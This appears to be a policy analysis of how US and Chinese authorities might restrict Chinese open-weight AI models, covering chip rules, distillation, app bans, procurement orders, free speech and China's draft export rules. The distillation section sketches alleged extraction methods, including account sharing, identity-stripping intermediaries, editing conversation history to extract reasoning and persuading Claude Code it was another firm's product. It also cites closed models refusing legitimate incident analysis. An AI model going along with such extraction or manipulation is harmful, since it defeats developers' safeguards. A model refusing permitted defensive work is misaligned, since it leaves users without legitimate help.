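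In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms could be a sign of military use. It added that a foreign company doing such training might be added to the Entity List if the model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning discouraged some kinds of chip rental but did not clearly prohibit them.

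### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

BIS issued a rule on remote access to chips on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms restrictions, including Russia and Iran.

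That is a small amount for a developer that wants to train a leading model. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the AI Diffusion Rule had let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence, as a low-volume order. A customer can't easily avoid the limit by splitting a training run between buildings, because BIS adds up the chips in data centres that share work.

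The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Indonesia bought Nvidia chips for local customers and now wants to rent them to Moonshot, the change of use needs a licence. Centres that were already renting large amounts to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. A supplier must ask who owns a data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. BIS also requires a licence for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier reports the shipment.

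BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. It had previously told companies that a cloud provider doesn't export anything to its customers because it doesn't ship them anything. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over such services, which suggests it didn't think it already had that power. Congress hasn't passed the bill. BIS now argues that its 2023 rule covered much of this renting all along. If a court disagrees, Chinese developers may regain some of their access.

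Moonshot's abandoned deal for chips in Indonesia is the best evidence that the rule matters. The company now has to find those chips elsewhere, do without them or use Chinese ones. But it is too early to see any effect on models. Developers have probably trained their next few releases already, or have the chips to do so, and outsiders may not notice if a model comes out a few months late.

The rule depends on who rents the chips, regardless of whose model they run. A German company can rent 10,000 Nvidia chips to run Kimi K3, as long as it isn't supplying the computing power to a Chinese company. So a chip shortage that makes it hard for Moonshot to serve its own customers has little effect on others who want to use its published models.

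### Whether scarcity leads to open release

Cheung and Wang argue that China supports open weights partly because it is short of chips. A country that can't match American spending on hardware can publish its models and let developers worldwide improve them. Chinese chipmakers also benefit, because they can adapt their products to a published model without asking its developer. This could gradually reduce Nvidia's advantage from CUDA, the software most AI developers use to program its chips.

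An individual company might also release open weights for a simpler reason. Every customer of a closed model uses the developer's chips, but anyone else who hosts an open-weight model supplies their own. A company like Moonshot can therefore become well known around the world without having enough computing power to serve everyone who wants its model.

However, developers also give other reasons for publishing weights. Li said Zhipu saw it could become famous by publishing them and still earn money from its API. He also thought American customers would never trust a Chinese company's API, so publishing was the only way into their market. Both reasons would still apply if Zhipu had all the chips it wanted.

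The behaviour of other companies is also hard to explain by a shortage of chips alone. ByteDance is subject to the same American controls but keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models but holds back the strongest. Chinese media reported that its engineers wanted to release everything, while its managers cared more about API income. Mistral and OpenAI publish weights too, although neither is subject to American controls on sales to China. ByteDance and Alibaba are much bigger than Moonshot or Zhipu and can probably afford more computing power, so their holding models back would fit the argument that companies short of chips are the most likely to publish. But they also have more customers to lose by giving a model away.

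Chip scarcity is probably one of several reasons Chinese developers publish their models' weights, but nobody has measured how much it matters. If it matters a lot, tighter chip controls would make the next Chinese model weaker than it would otherwise be, but would also make its developer more likely to publish the weights, which no government could then recall.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, gives a developer short of chips another way to catch up, because the developer gains some of the benefit of training that another company paid for. Many developers legitimately distil their own large models into smaller ones, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google prohibit customers from using their models to build a competitor.

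In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese companies had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Lawfare. A White House memo in April made a similar accusation that was not limited to Anthropic. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*).

The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the most detailed official accusation on 8 September 2026, in joint advisory AA26-251A. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to WaterISAC's summary, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies believe the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini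 and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

*US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) describes the alleged methods. The companies bought many premium accounts and shared them among teams, or sent requests through intermediaries that removed identifying information. Moonshot switched its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. MiniMax tried to persuade Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product. DeepSeek collected models' step-by-step reasoning, which can teach another model more than the answers alone.

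Neither Paganini's account nor Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* includes a reply from any of the six companies. In July, Moonshot had disputed a similar accusation about Kimi K3.

The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy. This is harder to establish than the existence of the fraudulent accounts. An American developer can count suspicious requests, but it can't see how much of a Chinese company's training data came from them, or how good the model would have been without that data. American developers also have a commercial interest in the claim, because cheap Chinese models take customers from them. The allegations may well be true, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from copying.

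American developers also warn that a distilled model may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and so might help someone make a biological weapon, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

### Proposed penalties and the developers' own defences

Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to identify organisations in China and Russia that improperly copy American models. As drafted in April 2026, it would have officials consider adding them to the Entity List or using the president's emergency economic powers under a 1977 law. Those powers can do far more damage than a listing because they let the president freeze a company's property and stop Americans from doing business with it. A report by the House committee on China recommended referring cases to the Justice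 Department for prosecution and asked the Commerce Department to consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US government had not listed any company for distillation by mid-October. If it did list one, Zhipu's experience suggests the company could keep publishing models. Emergency sanctions might hurt a company like Moonshot much more, since it wants foreign investors and paying customers. They would also affect Americans who deal with the company, and might push it to rely on Chinese money and chips.

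Developers are also taking their own steps to prevent copying. Anthropic announced new defences in October. It stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which had let them extract the model's reasoning, and built a system to detect bulk copying. It also reduces the number of requests suspicious accounts can make, and charges them for some malicious requests even if they get nothing useful back. The company says these measures have cut the amount of reasoning people can extract by 90% to 99%, and that its detection system wrongly flags legitimate use less than 0.1% of the time.

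These are Anthropic's own figures. The copiers have also adapted before. OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek's activity changed and continued after OpenAI introduced countermeasures. Anthropic also admits that its defences cost it revenue and could hinder honest customers. If only some companies adopt such defences, the copiers can move to a less protected model, so Anthropic wants other developers and cloud providers to adopt them too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about suspected copying.

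The three agencies recommend this kind of sharing, along with better detection. They also suggest secretly giving suspected copiers worse answers, so that the copiers don't know to change their methods. A legitimate company with several employees sharing one account might then be mistaken for a copier and get worse answers without knowing why.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that abilities built on distillation may not last as American companies get better at preventing it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He may be right that companies relying on distillation will struggle to keep up with later American models, but anything Kimi K3 may have learned from Fable 5 is now in a file that anyone can download. Other developers can distil Kimi K3 on their own machines, where Anthropic can't detect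 them or cut off their access.

### What the tools can change

Chip controls are the most likely of these tools to affect later models, because every developer needs computing power and China can't yet make enough good chips. Defences against distillation might also slow some developers, although nobody knows by how much. An Entity List entry puts a little more pressure on a Chinese company that already can't buy the best chips. None of these measures makes a developer test its next model or give it better safeguards, and a company that has to economise might spend less on both.

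The government could offer to relax a restriction in return for better testing, as it did when it let Anthropic switch Fable 5 back on. But this would be harder with a listed company. The committee that runs the Entity List, made up of officials from several departments, can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Zhipu might reasonably doubt that doing everything BIS asked would get it off the list.

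A listing could make repairs harder. An American researcher who finds a flaw in GLM-5.2 may need a licence to send Zhipu the unpublished technical details, because the restrictions cover technical knowledge as well as goods. She could avoid the licence requirement by publishing the details, but then criminals would learn about the flaw at the same time as Zhipu.

Export controls and sanctions can't change a published model because they work by denying things to its developer, and people who hold copies don't depend on the developer for any of those things. If sanctions put Zhipu out of business, people could still run their copies of GLM-5.2, but Zhipu could no longer publish a repaired version.

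## Rules for hosts, cloud providers and buyers at home

A government that can't give orders to a developer abroad can still give them to companies at home that supply or use the developer's model. Suppose an American insurer uses Kimi K3, a model made by Moonshot in Beijing, to answer customers' questions. The insurer downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and runs them on servers rented from a cloud company. The US government can give orders to the insurer, Hugging Face and the cloud company, which are all American. None of them made the model, so an order can usually only make them stop supplying or using it, or put filters around it.

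### From the host to the user

A government can order a host in its territory to delete a model's page if a law makes the weights illegal or lets officials restrict them. The EU's Digital Services Act lets anyone notify a host of illegal content, and a host that knows about it and leaves it up can become liable. But few laws make a model's weights illegal. The United States has no law written for this purpose and would probably rely on the Commerce Department's power over foreign technology.

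If Hugging Face deleted a Chinese model, Americans could still download it from ModelScope. Similarly, China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but Chinese developers get many of the same files from ModelScope or from mirrors, which are sites that copy another site's contents. Developers can also release models without a host, as Mistral did with its first model in 2023. It used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people download pieces of a file from one another's computers. This is less convenient for the biggest models, because a trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits each and somebody has to keep the file online, but a determined company or criminal group could still get the model this way.

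The host would also have to recognise the model. Nvidia publishes its own quantised copy of GLM-5.2, so an order against Z.ai's page alone would leave Nvidia's copy available. An order against every derivative would be much harder to carry out. Alibaba's Qwen models alone are the base for about 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. People who publish derivatives also don't always name the original model.

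Inference providers are easier to supervise, because officials can check their contracts and payment records. A government could prohibit them from selling access to a particular model, or require them to log its use and filter its answers. Customers could then switch to a provider abroad or a small one that ignores the rule. They could also rent ordinary servers from a cloud company and load the weights themselves, since cloud companies don't normally inspect what their customers run.

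The last point of control is the user. A government can decide which models its own agencies use and make its contractors follow the same rule. Regulators of banks or power companies may be able to restrict those businesses too. Restricting everyone else takes a broader law, which officials would struggle to enforce against a company running a private copy with no outside connection. Some users don't know they have a foreign model. Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, and a customer would see only Anysphere's name on it.

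### The DeepSeek app in Italy, South Korea and Germany

Governments can also use app stores to restrict access, but only to a developer's own app. Three data protection authorities did this, or tried to, after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January what personal data it collected and where it kept the data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the two Chinese companies behind the service to stop processing Italian users' data, but at least some people in Italy could still reach the website.

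South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got further with DeepSeek, which accepted its advice and suspended new downloads of the app in February, though existing users could keep using it. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The data included what people had typed, which went to a ByteDance affiliate. DeepSeek stopped sending it, revised its privacy policy and put the app back in South Korean stores on 28 April. The country's foreign, trade and defence ministries separately blocked DeepSeek on their own computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

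Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May to make its data transfers to China lawful or withdraw the app. DeepSeek did neither, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Her report was a notice rather than an order, so the two companies had to decide for themselves whether to remove the app.

None of the three authorities restricted the weights. People in Italy, South Korea and Germany could still download DeepSeek's R1 model from Hugging Face throughout. Microsoft had added R1 to its Azure cloud service on 29 January, the day before the Garante's order. The authorities were enforcing privacy law, and someone in Milan who runs R1 on her own computer sends no personal data to China.

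The South Korean case is the clearest example so far of a foreign AI developer changing its conduct because a regulator asked. The commission had leverage because DeepSeek wanted its app back in the stores. It would have had much less leverage to get DeepSeek to fix the weights, which South Koreans could get whether or not DeepSeek cooperated.

### What American agencies may use

The US government also began by restricting DeepSeek's app and website. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency started blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department kept it off government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, Virginia, New York and Tennessee were among the states that set similar rules for their own staff. Congress later barred DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the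 investment firm that founded it, from the Pentagon through the defence act for fiscal year 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026).

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a government-wide procedure for excluding suppliers. Congress passed it after the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had told agencies to stop using software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Under the procedure, described in Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, a council of officials from several agencies investigates a supplier and can recommend excluding it. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for military systems and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The supplier has 30 days to respond to the recommendation, and can challenge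 an order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of receiving notice. The first order under the act came in September 2025 and required the intelligence agencies to remove products from Acronis, a Swiss data-protection company.

Most accounts say DHS secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026, but CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives the date as 26 June. It became public only on 19 October. Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and remove its products at once unless they get an exception, for example because they need a product for an essential task. DHS will review the order every year.

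The order requires agencies to remove DeepSeek's own products and other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That wording plainly covers a chatbot that an American company has built on DeepSeek's weights. It is less clear whether it covers a model trained partly on DeepSeek's answers, or ordinary software containing one of DeepSeek's free programming libraries.

Contractors with the relevant clause in their contracts must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors have supplied or used such a product, and report any they find within three business days (Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026)). A software company that sells to both the Treasury and private customers may find it simpler to drop DeepSeek altogether than to maintain two versions of its product, so the order could affect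 businesses that it doesn't formally cover.

DHS's reasons for ordering agencies to remove DeepSeek products apply more to the app than to the weights. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) lists the concerns as data stored on Chinese servers, personal details collected when people create accounts, and federal employees' prompts reaching the Chinese authorities. An agency that ran the weights on its own isolated server would have none of these problems. DHS also said the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses, but IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the research DHS cited was about DeepSeek's iPhone app. There are better grounds for caution about the weights, such as CAISI's tests of Chinese models for hijacking, and the government may have unpublished evidence.

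The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders under the same act. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) says both are narrower than the civilian order and give no reasons. Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* reports that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security.

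DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer named in the civilian order. The order doesn't stop an agency from replacing DeepSeek with Qwen or Kimi. In September 2026 Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

### Powers over private companies

The government's broadest power over private use of foreign technology comes from an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2019. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit or set conditions on transactions that pose an unacceptable risk and involve information and communications technology from a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China. The order's definition of a transaction includes installing or using a product, so a free download might count. Commerce could in principle tell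 Hugging Face to stop distributing a model and cloud companies to stop selling access to it.

The Commerce Department used this power against Kaspersky in 2024. It banned the company from selling its software in the United States and, a few months later, from sending updates to American customers. It didn't penalise people who kept using the software, but their protection got worse once the updates stopped. An order against a Chinese open-weight model could have the same drawback. If American hosts had to remove every version of GLM-5.2, a hospital that already had a copy would find it harder to get a corrected version.

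Commerce drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open models in summer 2025, but White House advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them, according to Axios reporting cited in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. The release of Kimi K3 and White House staff changes revived the idea in July 2026. By then officials had also considered sanctioning Chinese developers and publishing security warnings about their models. Another option was an executive order to set security standards for American hosts of Chinese models and expose those hosts to liability. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred to ban particular models rather than all of them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

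Liability could change hosts' behaviour even without a ban. If an American inference provider might have to pay damages when a customer used Kimi K3 to break into a company, it would have to build that risk into its prices, screen its customers or drop the model. A large cloud company with many other products would probably drop it first. A small provider that sells only cheap access to open models might keep offering it, especially if it had little money to lose in a lawsuit.

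In November, officials were discussing a milder requirement that companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes this as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb, a likely target, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. It told Reuters that it uses only a few Chinese models and that running them through approved American providers keeps its data separate (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

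Congress has mostly responded by investigating companies that use Chinese models. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the House homeland security committee and the select committee on China, wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April 2026 and to the delivery company DoorDash in July, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). In November they published their findings and twelve recommendations. They want to ban all Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure such as power and water. The investigation did not establish that using Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak at any of the three companies, as Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes.

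By December 2026, the binding American rules applied to government systems and the companies that supply them.

| Measure | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rules against DeepSeek on government devices, made by individual agencies and states | In force, the earliest since January 2025 |
| Orders removing DeepSeek from federal systems under the 2018 act | In force; the civilian order became public in October 2026 |
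| Commerce rule on Chinese models in American supply chains | Officials drafted rules in 2025; there is no public record of an adopted one |
| Sanctions or Entity List entries for distillation | Officials threatened them in July 2026; none reported by mid-October |
| Security requirements and liability for American hosts | The press reported this as an option in July 2026 |
| Compulsory disclosure of Chinese models by companies | Officials were discussing it in November 2026 |
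| Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and sensitive infrastructure | Two House chairmen recommended it in November 2026 |
| Bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | It advanced in Congress in September 2026 but is not law |

### Whether to ban foreign models more widely

People who favour restrictions can point out that most users are not determined to evade them. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, because it attracts developers looking for good prices, but they get their models through a marketplace that the government can regulate. If American hosts and clouds dropped Kimi K3, companies like Airbnb would almost certainly choose another model rather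 than route customer data through an obscure foreign provider to save money.

The restrictions might not have to be formal. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, has predicted that officials will create just enough legal uncertainty to make every regulated business back away from Chinese models. He also warned that if officials frighten the big cloud companies, startups will move to "sketchier providers". The startups would be using the same weights with less security.

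CNAS, a Washington think tank that studies national security, gives two main reasons for wanting less use of Chinese models (CNAS 2026). One is that widespread use makes other countries dependent on Chinese developers, which gives Beijing leverage. The other is that it spreads any security flaws in the models. Removing the models from mainstream hosts and clouds would help with both problems, because they grow with ordinary use. For example, a bank that never installs GLM-5.2 can't lose files to an attack that hijacks the model.

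A ban would do much less to prevent misuse. A ransomware gang has no licence or shareholders to protect, and it can download a model from abroad or use the copy it already has. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) accepts that someone will strip the safeguards from each powerful new release and misuse it, but he opposes an outright ban because American companies have good uses for the models.

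His main example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish studying an attack from launching one. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse their requests, but weaker evidence that they need a Chinese one. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give selected security firms access to their strongest cyber models, and a wider version of these might have served Hugging Face just as well. An American open-weight model could also work if it were good enough. Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI all publish such models, but Garbarino and Moolenaar themselves concluded that the United States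 lacks open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance. A ban would therefore hurt defenders more now than it would once American models improve.

Opponents also say a ban would protect American companies from competition. The House investigation found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban with the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. According to the article, those tariffs raised prices and reduced choice and innovation at home while Chinese cars took over other markets. The comparison is imperfect because people can't copy a car for free, as they can an open-weight model. If anything, this strengthens the case against a ban, since a tariff at least keeps most of the cars out.

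More than 200 companies and organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter defending open weights, which Microsoft's page of the same name (2026) dates to 24 July. The signatories concede that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue against prohibition because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability. They also say that relying on a few closed developers creates single points of failure. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) observes that the letter doesn't mention China, so its argument is for open weights in general, and someone could accept all of it and still want to restrict Kimi K3.

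Restrictions would cost many of the signatories money. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models on their clouds, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and DoorDash uses Chinese models in its operations. Smaller signatories include inference providers such as Together AI and Fireworks AI. OpenAI signed and Anthropic did not, but The New York Times reported that both were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which compete with their products at much lower prices. These interests are a reason to give more weight to independent tests than to the companies' claims about security, though they don't make either side wrong.

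Just Security's article recommends that the government test Chinese models and gather evidence about their risks, while using other measures to weaken their developers, rather than ban the models or do nothing. It cites a CAISI test in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. That result would justify keeping the model out of public chatbots, but it doesn't show that removing the model from Hugging Face would stop scammers.

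Companies can also reduce some of the risk without giving up the models. DoorDash told the House investigators that it treats a model's inputs, answers and proposed actions as untrusted. It also accepts only safe file formats and checks each file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This check can detect changes made on the way, but not flaws in the original weights.

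### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, does little to limit rules about government purchases, because a government can choose its own software. An order forcing Hugging Face to delete a model would be easier to challenge on free speech grounds. The closest precedents are from the 1990s, when the United States regulated strong encryption software as if it were a weapon, and people could need an export licence to post the code online.

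Under the export rules, the government let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book that contained encryption code, but not a floppy disk with the same code on it. He sued, and a federal judge ruled against him in 1996. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. The court held that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. But it withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it didn't decide whether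 the export rules were lawful.

Programmers write and read source code, but nobody can read a trillion weights in the same way, so a court might see a model as closer to a machine than to a book. On the other hand, researchers publish weights so that others can study them, much as Bernstein wanted to share his program. Even if a court accepted that weights are speech, the government could still restrict them for what they do. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York agreed that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. Officials could make the same argument about a model that writes working cyberattacks.

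Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, couldn't rely on the First Amendment, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under it, but American hosts and readers could. In 1965 the court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. But in January 2025 it upheld a law that prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The court accepted that Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users. That reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's app much better than a ban on its weights, which send no data to China when someone runs them locally.

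A Commerce Department rule would also be open to challenge because the department's supply-chain power rests on the 1977 emergency powers act, which doesn't let the president restrict imports of "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to restrict TikTok in 2020. A host could argue that model weights are informational materials too. Congress could avoid that problem by passing a new law, as it did with TikTok, but a host could still challenge that law under the First Amendment.

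## What the developer's own government can require

The Chinese government could have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, because the company's managers and staff are in China. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could also have blocked DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, and infers that officials didn't consider the risks of publishing these models unacceptable.

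Moving abroad may not free a company from this power. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before the American company Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese security review then led to the deal being reversed.

But even Beijing has to act before the weights are public, because it can't recall copies that people abroad have already taken.

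### Rules for public services

China's main regulation on generative AI is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. It applies to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. They must use lawful training data and keep prohibited political content out of their models' answers. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities.

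The Measures exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a company that only uploaded weights to a foreign host would probably fall outside them. But most leading Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China, so they have to train their models with the rules in mind. Webster notes that published Chinese models have some political restrictions built into their weights. The Measures can therefore affect what a model tells someone in Germany about Chinese politics, but they do much less to stop that person from using the model to attack a German company.

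### How the idea of tiers became a draft rule

Several Chinese legal scholars want stricter rules for stronger open-weight models. In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable at which Chen Bing, a professor at Nankai University, proposed three tiers, as Cheung and Wang report:

- Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would file information with a regulator and could then publish.
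- Frontier and strategically important technology would have to pass a security assessment and comply with export controls.
- Developers would generally not publish core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. These are academic proposals, and although a court hosted the discussion of Chen's, that didn't make it law. But in late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience, which suggests that officials were at least comfortable with the idea.

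The Commerce Ministry was already discussing limits with developers. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* cites a July Reuters report that the ministry had spent a month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. Reuters relied on three unnamed people. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* quotes passages in which the sources said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether the limits would ever take effect. Cheung and Wang add that officials discussed possibly treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. So the ministry was worried about losing valuable technology as well as misuse.

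These meetings were probably part of preparing the export rule that the ministry proposed in October. The CCTV account later said officials had begun work on the rule in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers quoted in the same post said the text adopted several of the companies' suggestions, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*.

### The October export proposal

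On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of export-controlled technology. Companies may not export technology in the prohibited category and need a licence to export technology in the restricted category. The previous revision, in July 2025, added methods for making lithium-ion batteries, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

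The law firm Akin explains in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that a model's weights would fall into the restricted category if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten for certain capabilities. ChinaTalk found that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the training threshold. The largest had used about a fifth of that much computation. Four recent models, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters.

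The top-ten condition could cover many more models. The draft doesn't name a ranking body. The measures it lists include safety, training efficiency and the number of requests a model receives, so a fairly weak model could be restricted because many people use it. A developer could avoid the size limit by building a slightly smaller model, but that model would still be restricted if it ranked in the top ten.

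A company's obligations would depend on how it supplies the model. The table combines the Commerce Ministry's answers to reporters with an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

| How a restricted model would reach people abroad | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | No technology export licence |
| As a lightweight version on the user's device | No technology export licence |
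| On the Chinese developer's own cloud servers abroad | A licence, which could be automatic |
| As newly published open weights | A licence, which could be automatic |
| As weights delivered to a particular foreign customer | A licence, normally without the automatic procedure |
| As weights that are already public | No licence |

Under this arrangement, Moonshot could find it harder to supply a restricted model to one bank in Singapore than to release it to everyone in the world. That makes more sense if Beijing wants to control private sales of technology while keeping the benefits of open release than if it wants to prevent misuse, since the bank is much less likely than some member of the public to use the model to attack a hospital.

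The ministry says automatic licensing would let companies export almost as soon as they apply, but the procedure could still give officials advance notice of a release. Officials could also later exclude models with dangerous abilities from automatic licensing. However, ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public weights gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect.

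The draft would prohibit, not just restrict, exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if it met set performance thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The automatic licences apply only to restricted technology, so a company couldn't use one to publish a prohibited tool. It is less clear when a general-purpose model that can write such code would count as prohibited technology.

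### What is already in force

The proposed licences had not taken effect by early December. The consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposals on 3 December.

However, since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before transferring ownership abroad, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad or giving a foreign owner control of it. These cases don't explicitly include open publication, but ChinaTalk thinks it may be one reason the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract.

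On 23 October, a CCTV account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration procedure for open release and overseas licensing. MiniMax said its registration covered some recent and forthcoming models, according to Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the state media report didn't identify the models or the countries where people would use them. The registration form asks about the recipient and intended use, among other things, so completing it doesn't show that anyone has tested the model for dangerous abilities.

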